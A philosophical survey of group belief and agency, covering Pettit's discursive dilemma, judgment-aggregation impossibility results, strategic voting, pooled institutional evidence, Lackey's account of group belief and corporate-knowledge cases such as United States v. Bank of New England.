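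To refute Members Only, one must show that something else could affect a group's attitudes even once we have fixed who its members are and what attitudes they have. It isn't enough to show that outsiders decide who joins the group, or that the members' beliefs depend on their surroundings. Epstein compares a group's attitudes to an art collection. *Le Bonheur de vivre* depends for its existence on Henri Matisse, who painted it. The Barnes Collection, which includes the painting, depends on Albert Barnes, who made none of the works. So even if a collection consists entirely of artworks, the facts that make each work what it is don't determine that the works form this collection.

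The analogy shows only that Members Only isn't obvious. Epstein has also argued against it more directly. He argues that external facts help determine what a group does, and that a group's attitudes can't perform their functions unless they fit its actions, so external facts must help determine its attitudes too. Suppose the prize committee's charter, which a sponsor wrote, makes a vote valid only if the sponsor has published the shortlist. All five members think this has happened. Whether the committee has chosen a winner depends on whether they are right, although their attitudes are the same either way. A critic could say that the committee reached the same judgment in both cases and that only its legal effect differs. Epstein acknowledges that his argument depends on a functional view of attitudes, which a critic might reject.

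He also suggests a newer argument. George remembers "the categorical something-or-other", and Martha remembers "the something-or-other imperative". Together they have a thought about Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, relying on experts for what the phrase means. If neither could have this thought alone, the experts help determine what the pair thinks but not what either member thinks. Epstein says such cases are not yet worked out well enough to be conclusive.

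If Epstein is right, we can't infer that an organisation has few beliefs just because its members have few relevant attitudes. But rejecting Members Only doesn't imply that every group has more beliefs. The committee with the invalid vote might have one fewer judgment than its members think.

Archives and databases are not anyone's attitudes, so it is a further question whether their contents can be a group's beliefs. Epstein discusses Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, a man whose notebook works like a memory. Similarly, a group's beliefs might extend into its files. Epstein doubts this, and finds it more plausible that people and their equipment sometimes form a single system that has beliefs. He calls such systems hybrids, and says that corporations are better understood as hybrids than as groups. On this view, an accounting system can be part of the firm that has the belief.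 But one could still hold that groups, which consist only of people, have beliefs on few subjects.

### Which organisations have breadth

A state has beliefs on many subjects if any organisation does. California makes findings about dangerous chemicals, collects taxes, runs prisons and licenses drivers. Its records in all these areas still guide it after the officials who made them have left. A large firm's beliefs can be similarly broad. Brown & Williamson used scientific, legal and political methods to conceal what it knew, and these required information about all three fields. Morrison and Mota describe a "corporate mind" as a set of long-lived beliefs and intentions that drives an organisation's activity. "Long-lived" matters because a belief that disappears whenever an employee leaves is probably just the employee's.

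The members of a jury might hear evidence about guns, bank transfers and a failing marriage, and form opinions about all of them. But the jury as a group usually adopts only a verdict and then disbands. The prize committee lasts longer, but its record is almost entirely about novels and prizes, even if we add everything that follows from it.

A group's size doesn't determine how many beliefs it holds. A supreme court with nine judges can rule on taxes, marriage and fishing rights over several decades, and each ruling can affect later ones. A crowd of a million people, by contrast, may agree on only one demand.

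A state such as California could therefore meet Schmitt's requirement that an agent have beliefs on diverse topics, if its records and policies count as beliefs. Schmitt could still ask whether its officials reason jointly from them, and the officials would still have to understand words such as "chemical" that no statute fully defines. The prize committee, however, has only a narrow set of attitudes. To count it as an agent, we would have to accept that such a set is enough or that its members can supply the rest.

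## How connected questions separate a group's judgments from its members'

If each of the prize committee's three judgments were just what most of the judges thought, we would have little reason to count the committee as an agent in addition to the judges. Pettit's main reason for treating some groups as distinct subjects is that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. This can happen even when the group judges only three questions, if those questions are connected in a particular way.

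### Three party members and a budget

Pettit imagines a political party that makes policy by majority vote. In March it decides not to raise taxes, and in June it decides to raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to raise other spending. Suppose the party has three members and refuses to borrow, so it can't raise both kinds of spending without raising taxes. The members hold these views:

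| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member is consistent. A would increase defence spending by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes to increase both. But if the party follows the majority on every question, it will promise to increase both kinds of spending without raising taxes. No member supports that programme, and the party can't carry it out.

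Pettit calls this problem the *discursive dilemma*. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described it in courts with several judges, and Pettit argues that it can arise in any group that reasons about connected questions.

Majority votes on only two of these three questions can't conflict, because any two of the answers are compatible. If the party never considered other spending, it could keep taxes down and pay for defence with cuts elsewhere. If it never considered defence, it could pay for other spending by cutting defence. If it never considered taxes, it could raise them to pay for both.

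We can count how often the conflict would arise. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the budget rules out one, so each member can hold any of seven views. Three members can therefore hold 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations of views.

The majority chooses the forbidden programme only if at least two members support each of its three parts. That allows at most one dissent per part, or three in total. Every member must dissent from at least one part, because nobody holds the forbidden view. So each member must dissent from exactly one part, with no two dissenting from the same part. This can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so 6 of the 343 combinations produce the conflict, or about 1.7% if all are equally likely.

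That assumption is artificial, because members of a party influence one another and don't choose their views at random. If members held only A's, B's or C's view, each with equal probability, the conflict would arise in 6 of 27 cases, or about 22%. In a party of thousands, the assumption makes even more difference. If the members were spread evenly over all seven views, only three-sevenths of them would support each part of the forbidden programme, and the conflict wouldn't arise. If they were divided evenly between the views of A, B and C, two-thirds would support each part, and the conflict would be certain. We can therefore learn very little about real parties from the figure of 1.7%.

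### Which connections cause the problem

A set of judgments is *minimally inconsistent* if they can't all be true but would be consistent if we removed any one of them. The party's three majority judgments form such a set. As List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains, Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, and Franz Dietrich and List, found that these sets determine when majority voting is safe. For a group with an odd number of members, and at least three of them, the result is:

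- Majority judgments are always consistent if and only if no minimally inconsistent set of possible judgments on the agenda has more than two members.

Sets of two are safe because any two majorities of the same group have at least one person in common. That person accepts both majorities' judgments and is consistent, so the two judgments must be compatible. Three majorities need not have anyone in common. In the party, A and B oppose a tax rise, A and C support defence, and B and C support other spending, but nobody belongs to all three majorities.

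Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, give a condition that also covers groups of other sizes and rules that require more than a simple majority. We can derive it by counting dissents as before. Suppose a group has n members, a judgment needs m votes, and some minimally inconsistent set contains k judgments. Each member must dissent from at least one of the k judgments, so there must be at least n dissents. But the group will accept a judgment only if at most n − m members dissent from it. The group can therefore accept the whole set if and only if

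k(n − m) ≥ n.

For the party, k = 3, n = 3 and m = 2, so the left side is 3 and the conflict is possible. If the set had only two judgments, the left side would be 2 and the conflict would be impossible. A group of four is an exception to the rule about sets of three, because a majority of four is three people and 3 × (4 − 3) is less than 4. But it can split two against two and reach no answer.

*Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe 2010) extends the idea to groups whose members have unequal power. Suppose we pick, for each judgment in a minimally inconsistent set, a coalition with enough power to pass it. The paper's *Intersection Property* requires that, whichever coalitions we pick, at least one person belongs to all of them.

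The result also shows that majority voting can be safe from inconsistency even when the questions are connected. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe describe the safe cases as those in which every constraint is an implication with a single condition. Suppose the residents' association votes on whether to spend at least £100 on its summer fair, at least £200, and so on up to £10,000. These hundred questions are closely connected, since anyone who wants to spend at least £500 must also want to spend at least £400. But every minimal inconsistency is between two judgments, such as yes to £500 and no to £400, so majority voting is safe. It would also be safe for a hundred unconnected questions about benches, bees and paint. It is not safe for the party's three questions, because answers to two of them can together rule out an answer to the third.

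### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

One might hope that a cleverer way of counting votes would avoid the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can do so if it meets certain conditions. They considered a group of at least two people whose agenda includes two independent propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". They assumed that each member's judgments meet three requirements, and asked for a rule that would make the group's judgments meet them too:

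- **Completeness:** for every proposition on the agenda, accept either the proposition or its negation.
- **Consistency:** never accept both a proposition and its negation.
- **Deductive closure:** accept every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from those already accepted.

They also placed three conditions on the rule for combining the members' judgments:

- **Universal domain:** the rule must give a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member meets the three requirements.
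- **Anonymity:** the result must stay the same if members exchange their sets of judgments, so that nobody's votes have special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition must depend only on which members accept that proposition, and must depend on this in the same way for every proposition.

No rule satisfies all of these. In a group of three, for example, the first person might accept both P and Q, the second only P, and the third only Q. P, Q, and the negation of "P and Q" then have two supporters each. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who the supporters are, and by systematicity, it doesn't matter which proposition they support, so the group must accept all three propositions or none.

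If the group accepts all three propositions, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it hasn't accepted the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", so the group violates deductive closure by not accepting P.

The proof works for any larger odd number if we add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. In a group with an even number of members, "P and Q" and its negation can have the same number of supporters. The group would then have to accept both, which would violate consistency, or neither, which would violate completeness.

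Systematicity is the most controversial condition. List and Pettit admit that it is demanding, and a party might reasonably want to decide tax questions differently from defence questions. But rules other than majority voting also meet it, such as one that requires unanimity or a two-thirds majority for every proposition.

The party's agenda doesn't contain "P and Q", so the 2002 theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but a more general result that List reports does. That result covers any group of at least three people whose agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more judgments that would become consistent if we reversed some even number of them. The party's three majority judgments form such a set. If we reverse the ones about tax and defence, for example, the party would raise taxes, cut defence and spend more on other things, which it can afford. According to the result, if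 such a group's rule satisfies universal domain and systematicity and always gives complete and consistent results, then the group's judgments will always be those of one particular person, or always the exact opposite. Either way, the rule violates anonymity.

### What the party can give up

Since the party can't satisfy every condition, it must relax at least one. List and Pettit discuss six ways to do this, and we can apply each of them to the votes of A, B and C:

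| What the party relaxes | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Encourages members to converge until majority voting is safe | No result yet, because the present votes conflict |
| Anonymity | Lets a leader decide | The leader's programme |
| Systematicity | Decides some questions first and derives the rest | Depends on which questions come first |
| Completeness | Requires more than two-thirds support | No position on any question |
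| Consistency | Adopts the majority judgments and all that follows from them | It both supports and opposes more other spending |
| Deductive closure | Adopts the majority judgments and ignores what follows | It promises a budget it can't deliver |

List and Pettit consider the last two unattractive, because such irrational judgments could hardly guide what a group does. Requiring more than two-thirds support is coherent, but it would often leave a group unable to act.

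Members can converge without agreeing completely. They need only be able to stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. If their number is odd, the person in the middle will agree with the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments will be as consistent as that person's. The party can't form such a line at present. C is alone on taxes, B on defence and A on other spending, so three people would each need one of the line's two ends.

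A group that relaxes systematicity can use the *premise-based procedure*. It votes on some propositions, treats the results as premises, and accepts whatever follows from them. The party decided in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it treats those decisions as premises, it must reject more spending on other things in September, although B and C both want it.

This result is A's programme. If the party had voted on taxes and other spending first, it would have had to cut defence, which would have given it B's programme. If it had started with the two kinds of spending, it would have had to raise taxes, as C wants. The order of the votes decides which member gets her whole programme. Dietrich and List call such procedures path-dependent, and point out that whoever sets the order can manipulate the result.

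The party could also keep voting on each question separately but with different thresholds. For instance, it might refuse a tax rise only if all three members oppose it, and decide the other questions by majority. It could then adopt the forbidden programme only if nobody dissented on taxes and at most one member dissented on each kind of spending, which allows two dissents at most. Each of the three members must reject at least one part of the programme, so there would be at least three dissents and the party could not adopt it. With the present votes, the party would raise taxes and spend more on both.

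Pettit thinks that any group with a purpose will build up a record of judgments, and that some of them will eventually bear on a new question. When a new vote conflicts with its promise about taxes, the party could keep the September majority and withdraw the promise. But if it withdrew a promise every time this happened, neither its members nor the voters would take its promises seriously. Pettit concludes that such groups must often let past judgments settle new questions, although they may sometimes revise those judgments instead.

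### How far a group's judgments can differ from its members'

Since the majority's answers to the three questions are inconsistent, any complete and consistent programme the party adopts must go against the majority on at least one question. But the party could still adopt a programme that one of its members supports.

The prize committee can be in the same position. Suppose two judges think a novel is eligible but not the best entry, two think it is the best entry but not eligible, and the fifth thinks it is both. The judges then vote three to two that the novel is eligible and three to two that it is the best entry. Under the premise-based procedure, the novel wins the prize, although four of the five judges think it shouldn't. Still, the fifth judge agrees with the committee about everything. At least one judge will always do so when a conclusion depends on two premises, because the two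 majorities must overlap.

With three premises, a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Pettit describes an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that would protect them from electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and they can bear the loss of pay. Three employees each doubt a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so under the premise-based procedure the group decides to give up the pay rise.

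A group can also reach a conclusion that none of its members accept when different members decide different questions. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) discusses an example by Dietrich and List in which one team of experts decides whether p is true, and another decides whether q is true if p is. The first team accepts p but rejects "if p then q", and the second rejects p but accepts "if p then q". Neither team believes q, but the group adopts each team's answer to its own question and so concludes that q is true. A large organisation with specialised departments could easily reach a conclusion this way that no department would have reached alone.

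Unconnected questions need not have this effect, however many there are. Suppose the residents' association has three members, and each says yes to two of the questions about benches, the fair and bees, and no to a different one. The association will say yes to all three, and no member will agree with it on all of them. But two members support each answer, so the association doesn't need to overrule a majority on any question.

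So breadth doesn't itself force a group to depart from its members' majority judgments. It can still matter indirectly, because a court that has ruled on many subjects has more past judgments that might combine to settle a new case.

These theorems don't show that connected questions are enough to make a group an agent. Suppose a website asks strangers about the danger of electric shocks, the quality of a device and the cost, and applies the premise-based procedure to their answers. It might publish a conclusion that all the strangers reject. But if none of them hears of it or acts on it, we have no reason to think the strangers form an agent. Pettit's functional definition of an agent also requires a group to act on its judgments and revise them. Schmitt could accept all of these theorems, because they are about rules for combining several sets of judgments into one, which can be done whether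 or not the result is anyone's belief.

A group can be an agent without ever having made a judgment that its members reject. A prize committee whose judges always agreed would never have to overrule them. But it could still be disposed to stand by its earlier judgments if the judges did disagree, and Pettit's conditions cover such dispositions as well as past votes.

### Whether group agents reduce to their members

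In their book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit use such cases to argue that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) accepts that there are group agents but argues that this inference is invalid. It identifies two premises in List and Pettit's argument:

1. A group agent must often believe something that few of its members personally believe.
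2. A group agent's belief in one proposition must often depend on its members' attitudes to other propositions.

The first premise rules out the simple view that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. But the group's belief might consist in some weaker attitude that the members have to the same proposition. The employees don't believe that they should give up the pay rise, but after the vote each of them may accept the sacrifice as the group's decision and be ready to act on it. If the group's judgment consists in this acceptance, we can reduce it to its members' attitudes to the same proposition the group accepts.

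According to the same paper, the second premise is ambiguous, and on the only reading that makes it true, it is irrelevant to reducibility. One way to understand the ambiguity is that "depend on" may describe either how a judgment came about or what it consists in. The votes about danger and effectiveness explain how the employees came to accept the sacrifice, but it doesn't follow that the group's judgment *consists* in attitudes about those two questions. Similarly, two people may end up married because one of them missed a train, but missing a train isn't part of what being married consists in.

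List and Pettit can reply that the group's judgment comes before the members' acceptance of it. Pettit imagines the chair counting the votes on the premises and announcing that the group's intention is now fixed. At that moment, he says, no employee intends the group to give up the pay rise. The employees form that intention afterwards, because the group has decided, so the group's intention can't be made up of theirs.

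A critic could answer that the employees had already agreed to accept whatever the procedure produced, so the group's judgment depended on individual attitudes even when it was announced. But someone could agree to follow a procedure before anybody had mentioned electrocution, so that agreement is not an attitude to the sacrifice itself. The critic would therefore be giving up the idea that each group judgment reduces to the members' attitudes to the same proposition, and proposing a more complicated reduction to their votes on the premises and their acceptance of the procedure.

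List and Pettit can accept the more complicated reduction, because Pettit grants that the members' attitudes and relations determine the group's judgments. Their claim is more plausible if it means only that we can't work out a group's judgment on a question from its members' beliefs about that question.

According to the paper, they also claim that we can't predict facts about group agents from facts about their members. The paper argues that this claim is either false or uncontroversial. It is false if the facts about members include their votes and the procedure they follow, since anyone who knows these can work out what the employees will decide. If the claim is only that a list of the members' opinions about the sacrifice isn't enough to predict the decision, few people would disagree.

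### When members vote strategically

Moen objects to group agency for a different reason. Like Dennett, he thinks we should count something as an agent only if doing so helps us explain and predict its behaviour. We expect an agent to form beliefs in response to the evidence. But when a group uses the premise-based procedure, members who care about the conclusion may have reason to lie about the premises. The group may then adopt a judgment that the evidence clearly refutes.

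In his example, all three members of a party believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them deny that, if emissions cause warming, the party should support policies to reduce them. To prevent the party from supporting these policies, the two vote that emissions don't cause warming. The party thus adopts a view that none of its members holds. If we had treated the party as an agent that responds to evidence, we would have predicted the opposite. To explain what it did, we need to know what the two members believe and want.

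In this example, however, the two members don't need to lie. They are already a majority against the second premise, so the party wouldn't adopt the policies even if they voted honestly. Moen replies that lying may still be an easy precaution, in case other members change their minds or lie as well.

The prize committee is a better example for his argument. Suppose one of the two judges who think the novel eligible but not the best entry lies and votes that it is ineligible. The vote on eligibility is now three to two against, so the novel doesn't win, which is the result four of the five judges wanted. But the committee has recorded that the novel is ineligible, although three judges believe it is eligible. If the publisher sent proof of the date, an outsider who knew about it would not have expected this judgment.

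List and Pettit are aware of this problem. They say that a group needs a procedure that is *incentive compatible* with honesty, meaning that no member can get a result she prefers by misrepresenting what she thinks. According to Moen, they show that a procedure meets this standard when the group decides the relevant propositions independently and extra votes for a proposition never cause the group to reject it.

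The premise-based procedure can meet these conditions if the judges care only about the premises. A judge who only wants the committee to be right about eligibility has no reason to vote dishonestly, since a false vote could only make the committee more likely to get eligibility wrong. But a judge who cares about who wins may have a reason to lie, so List and Pettit suggest that groups might encourage members to care more about the reasons for a decision, perhaps by giving them social esteem for doing so. Moen considers this an idealisation and points out that List and Pettit themselves want their theory to apply to people who vote strategically when it suits them.

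Esteem seems too weak to make everyone honest. A better reply is that a group can be an agent without forming every judgment well. Pettit allows for occasional lapses, so the prize committee can still be an agent despite a few dishonest votes on eligibility. The strength of this reply depends on how often members lie and how often their lies change the result. Moen's examples don't establish either frequency, although he thinks such cases are common enough to make it unreliable to treat groups as agents.

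The committee's false judgment can also help us predict what it will do next. The secretary may tell the publisher that the novel is ineligible, and next year the committee may reject another novel with a similar publication date. Someone who knew only what the five judges privately believed about eligibility would expect neither. The judge's motive explains why the committee reached its judgment, and that judgment helps to explain what the committee does later. Pettit and Frank Jackson have argued that explanations at different levels can complement each other in this way. Moen agrees, but thinks that when members vote strategically, the group-level explanation often adds nothing useful.

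Moen also considers whether his argument would count against individual people. Linda, for example, wants to keep consuming as much as she does now, so she ignores the evidence that emissions cause warming. Like the party, she seems to form a belief to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Moen replies that the party, unlike Linda, contains smaller agents who plot against one another.

That difference is real, but someone who shares Moen's view of agency may not be able to rely on it. If agency depends on how well we can explain and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as rational, then it should matter only how often such predictions fail, not whether the failures come from scheming members or from wishful thinking. If the judges regularly lied about eligibility to help their favourite novels, the committee's judgments would reflect their tastes more than publication dates, and we would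 do better to study the judges.

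## When what members know counts as what the group knows

The judges can distort the committee's view of a novel by keeping quiet as well as by lying. Suppose one judge bought the winning novel the year before the entry period began and never mentions it. She has good evidence that the book is ineligible, but the committee has judged it eligible. If her evidence is also the committee's, the committee is ignoring evidence it has; otherwise, it has made an honest mistake.

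Popescu holds that members' beliefs can support a group's beliefs. One belief can support another by being evidence for it, so we need to know when a member's evidence is also the group's.

### Looking for an institution's evidence

Bratman doesn't give an account of an institution's evidence, so Brown tries to find one for him. Because he constructs institutions out of people's attitudes and social rules of procedure, she looks for the evidence in each.

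The outputs of the procedures can't serve as the institution's evidence. Some are decisions, such as a decision to pay a novelist, which aren't evidence of anything in the relevant sense. Others are propositions that the institution may have accepted for practical reasons. We could count only the outputs that are beliefs, but Bratman needs the notion of evidence to distinguish beliefs from the other outputs.

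The inputs seem more promising, since a committee usually considers evidence before it votes. But if a group's evidence were whatever it considered, the group could get rid of unwelcome evidence by refusing to look at it. For example, an oil company that wants to go on producing oil might refuse to consider well-established findings about climate change but consider fringe theories.

Brown also considers stricter versions of this proposal. Requiring that the inputs be true isn't enough, because a company might include a true claim only out of wishful thinking. Bratman can't require that the company know the inputs, since he has no account of institutional knowledge. He could require that the inputs come from a reliable procedure, but the company would still lack the findings it had refused to consider.

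This last objection depends on how the company avoided the findings. Someone who never opens a letter doesn't have the evidence inside it, though we may blame her for not looking. Similarly, if the findings never reached the company, we could say that it lacked evidence it should have had. But if the company's own scientists made the findings and its managers kept them off the agenda, it is much more natural to say that the company has the evidence because its scientists have it.

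### Pooling the members' evidence

Brown calls the simplest version of this idea the pooled account:

- An institution has a piece of evidence whenever at least one of its members has it, and never otherwise.

Requiring every member to have the evidence would be too strict. A government can have evidence that a foreign agent has hacked its tax system even if one minister missed the meeting about it. But Brown argues that pooling members' evidence makes an institution's evidence inconsistent, gives the institution too much of it, and conflicts with a common view about how evidence relates to belief.

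The inconsistency arises if any justified belief counts as evidence. One judge may justifiably believe, from the date on the copyright page, that a novel came out this year, while another justifiably believes, from a misprint in a catalogue, that it came out last year. The committee's evidence would then include both dates. Brown notes that this can't happen if only truths are evidence. One could also say that the judges' evidence is that the page gives one date and the catalogue another, and these two facts are compatible. Pooling could therefore survive this objection.

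The second objection is more serious. In Brown's example, X has been sexually harassing his colleague Y. Both know it, but neither tells anyone, since X wants to avoid punishment and Y has decided to deal with it in her own way. Nobody else in their department has any evidence of it. The department wants to eliminate harassment and has excellent procedures for handling complaints.

On the pooled account, the department has evidence of the harassment because X and Y do. But then its inaction is puzzling, since it is so committed to stopping harassment, and we might blame it for doing nothing. Brown thinks it more plausible that the department has no such evidence.

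She also considers a stricter account, on which most members must have the evidence and it must be common knowledge that they do. Suppose X has harassed many of his colleagues, so that most of the department knows and knows that the others know, but nobody makes a complaint. Brown thinks it may still be plausible that the department lacks the evidence and isn't morally to blame for failing to punish X. Individual members, most obviously X, may be to blame, and the department may be legally liable.

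This version is less convincing. If most people in a department know about a serial harasser and none of them reports him, we might doubt that its procedures are as good as they look. It also matters which members know. If the head of department knows, and her job includes acting on such information, it is hard to say the department has no evidence merely because nobody filled in a form.

We might therefore say that a group has a piece of evidence once it reaches someone whose role is to receive it. This gives the right result in Brown's original case if X and Y have no such role. But if X handles complaints of harassment, the department would have the evidence as soon as he harassed Y, although he is the person least likely to use it. We would have to add that he must receive the evidence *in* that role, but it isn't obvious what that involves when he already knows everything a complaint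 would tell him.

Brown's third objection relies on the widely held view that something is part of your evidence only if you believe it. Suppose only one of an institution's twenty members knows a certain fact. If an institution knows only what most of its members know, it doesn't know that fact. If its knowledge doesn't depend on what its members know, then one member's knowing the fact doesn't show that the institution knows it. Yet the pooled account counts the fact as part of the institution's evidence. The institution could find out by asking her, but Brown points out that if this were enough, a person's evidence would include everything they could learn from Wikipedia.

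Someone could defend pooling by denying that evidence must be believed. Bratman has a further reason to deny it, because he uses evidence to explain what makes an acceptance a belief. His explanation would be circular if we had to know what an institution believes before we could say what its evidence is.

### Supporting an action without being evidence

Bratman doesn't need pooled evidence to explain how the committee can intend to pay the novelist. The treasurer's knowledge of cheques supports that intention because she uses it to carry out the committee's decision. Y's knowledge of the harassment plays no such part in anything her department does. So one can agree with Brown about Y and still hold that members supply what a group needs to act.

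The committee's *belief* that the novel is eligible is harder to explain. Bratman might say that the committee believes this if its judgment follows the judges' evidence in the right way. Under its procedure, for example, the judges might vote according to what they have read and reopen the question if anyone reports a problem. We could then explain why the judgment is a belief without assuming that the committee has any evidence of its own.

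Brown could reply that we also want to know whether the committee's belief is justified. If one judge has hidden her early copy, the others may have voted reasonably on all the evidence they had. To decide whether the *committee* was reasonable, we need to know whether her copy counts against its judgment, and an account that mentions only individuals' evidence doesn't settle that. Brown thinks we need institutional evidence to make this kind of evaluation.

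Popescu faces a similar choice. If members' beliefs support a group's belief by being the group's evidence for it, her view has the same problems as pooling. If they only help explain how the group came to have the belief and can act on it, the harassment case doesn't count against her view, but the support is weaker than the support a person's beliefs give one another.

### Lackey's account of group belief

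Jennifer Lackey connects a group's beliefs to its members' beliefs more directly than Bratman does. On her account, as Broncano-Berrocal reports it, a group believes a proposition if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe it, and
2. adding together the bases of their beliefs does not produce a substantively incoherent set.

A group's operative members are those with the authority to decide its view. They may be everyone in a crowd or the board in a company.

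Lackey's main reason for the first condition is that groups can lie. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) describes Lackey's imagined case of a tobacco company whose board members all know that smoking causes cancer. They formally accept that smoking is healthy so that the company can tell the public it is. If this acceptance were the company's belief, the company would be saying what it believed and so wouldn't be lying. On Lackey's account, the company believes that smoking causes cancer because its directors do.

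The second condition excludes cases such as that of an English department whose members agree that Sarah Peters is the best candidate for a job. Half of them think so because they think she is highly qualified. The other half want to sabotage the department and think she is "best" because she is highly unqualified and would do the most damage. Lackey denies that the department believes she is the best candidate. Broncano-Berrocal mentions another explanation, that the two halves mean different things by "best" and so don't agree on anything.

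If Lackey is right, even the prize committee holds many beliefs. All five judges believe that novels have authors and that money can buy food, and their reasons are presumably compatible. Lackey doesn't think a committee's remit limits what it can believe. The second of the three conflicting claims, that groups hold beliefs on few subjects, would then be false for nearly every group of people, even if we ignore archives and policies. But the committee still wouldn't know how to pay a prize if only the treasurer knew. The judges might also agree that a novel is the best entry for conflicting reasons, with some thinking its narrator honest and others thinking him a liar. On Lackey's view, the committee might then not believe that the novel is the best, though Popescu allows such conflicts.

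Broncano-Berrocal offers a counterexample to the second condition. Three pupils have to find out whether a triangle on the board is equilateral, using only protractors. One correctly measures each angle as 60 degrees. Another misreads his protractor and gets 61 degrees for each, and the third has a faulty protractor and gets 62. All three conclude that the angles are equal and that the triangle is equilateral. Their measurements contradict one another, so Lackey's account implies that the group doesn't believe the triangle is equilateral. It also implies that if the pupils then measured the sides with a ruler and found them equal, the group would acquire this belief for the first time. It seems more accurate to say that the ruler would confirm what the group already believed.

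Broncano-Berrocal doesn't think such examples can refute an account by themselves, since a different story often produces a different reaction. But the pupils and the English department differ in a relevant way. The pupils' disagreement about the size of the angles doesn't affect what they do with their conclusion, while the two halves of the department will probably disagree about what to do next if Peters turns out to be brilliant. Bratman's condition about divergence, which concerns whether a disagreement affects how the group's attitude functions, would separate the two cases better than a ban on incoherent bases.

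The first condition has a different problem, because people often hide what they believe. In one of Broncano-Berrocal's examples, every member of a board finds the chief executive obnoxious but behaves as if he were pleasant, because a promotion depends on it. Each member thinks the others like the executive. On Lackey's account, the board believes that he is obnoxious. A shareholder who gave the directors a private questionnaire might conclude the same. But nobody at a board meeting will use this belief as a premise, so it won't help us predict what the board will decide about his contract. On a functional definition, it is therefore a poor candidate for the *board's* belief, even though every director holds it.

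Hyska raises a further difficulty about lies. A drug company's spokesperson doesn't know whether its opioid pills are safe when crushed. She guesses that the company thinks they are, and announces that they are safe. The directors know from confidential tests that they are not, but they learn of her statement only afterwards. On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something it doesn't believe. It hasn't necessarily lied, because a lie also requires an intention to deceive, and the directors couldn't have intended to deceive anyone with a statement they hadn't heard of.

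In a second version, an executive deliberately keeps the spokesperson and the directors apart so that nobody can accuse the company of lying. Hyska argues that this is the kind of evasion Lackey wants to prevent. To call it a lie, Lackey needs an account of group intention on which a company can intend to deceive even when few or none of its members know about the deception. Such an account would be hard to reconcile with her view that a group's beliefs depend on what its members believe.

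### A bank and its tellers

Courts must answer such questions when a company's guilt depends on what it knew. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 large cash withdrawals from a branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he handed one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. American law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 within fifteen days. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury issued a subpoena.

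A bank committed a crime only if it *willfully* failed to report, which required knowledge of the reporting rules. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew within the scope of the employee's job. The judge added that the bank's knowledge was also the sum of what all its employees knew, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all three parts.

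This goes further than the pooling Brown criticises, which gives an institution only evidence that some member already has. Suppose one employee knew the bank had to report cash payments above $10,000, and another knew that several cheques cashed together count as one payment. Under the judge's instruction, the bank would know it had to report McDonough's withdrawals even if the two employees had never spoken and neither had reached that conclusion.

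The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. McDonough and two former head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, were acquitted. The bank argued on appeal that the instruction allowed a conviction merely for poor internal communication. Bownes (1987), in *United States v. Bank of New England*, rejected this argument for the federal appeals court and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". He reasoned that large companies divide tasks and knowledge among their employees, so a company shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no single employee had combined that knowledge.

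The jury also had to find that the bank acted willfully, and the judge didn't let it infer this just by adding up innocent employees' states of mind. The prosecution had to show either that an employee willfully failed to file a report or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In judging indifference, the jury could consider how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings.

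The jury also heard evidence that individual employees knew enough by themselves. As Bownes recounts, a former teller testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury may therefore have convicted the bank without adding together what its employees knew.

### Limits in later American cases

The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a similar instruction in a case about SAIC, a contractor that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. SAIC's contracts required it to avoid conflicts of interest. It also had business relationships with companies involved in such recycling. A jury found that SAIC had knowingly made false claims for payment, and the company owed about $6.5 million under the False Claims Act, including penalties and tripled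 damages.

The trial judge had told the jury to treat the employees' knowledge as one pool. The appeals court objected that the jury could then find that SAIC acted knowingly even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting relationships, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to discover conflicts. It quoted an earlier court's complaint that pooling combines "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who may never have had contact with each other. The court cancelled the judgment on the false claims but upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contract.

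The judges pointed out that intent in *Bank of New England* had depended on particular employees, but they didn't say the case was wrong. They also thought the False Claims Act already dealt with companies that divide up knowledge to avoid liability, because it covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge. If a company's structure kept it from learning the relevant facts, the government could try to prove that the company had been reckless.

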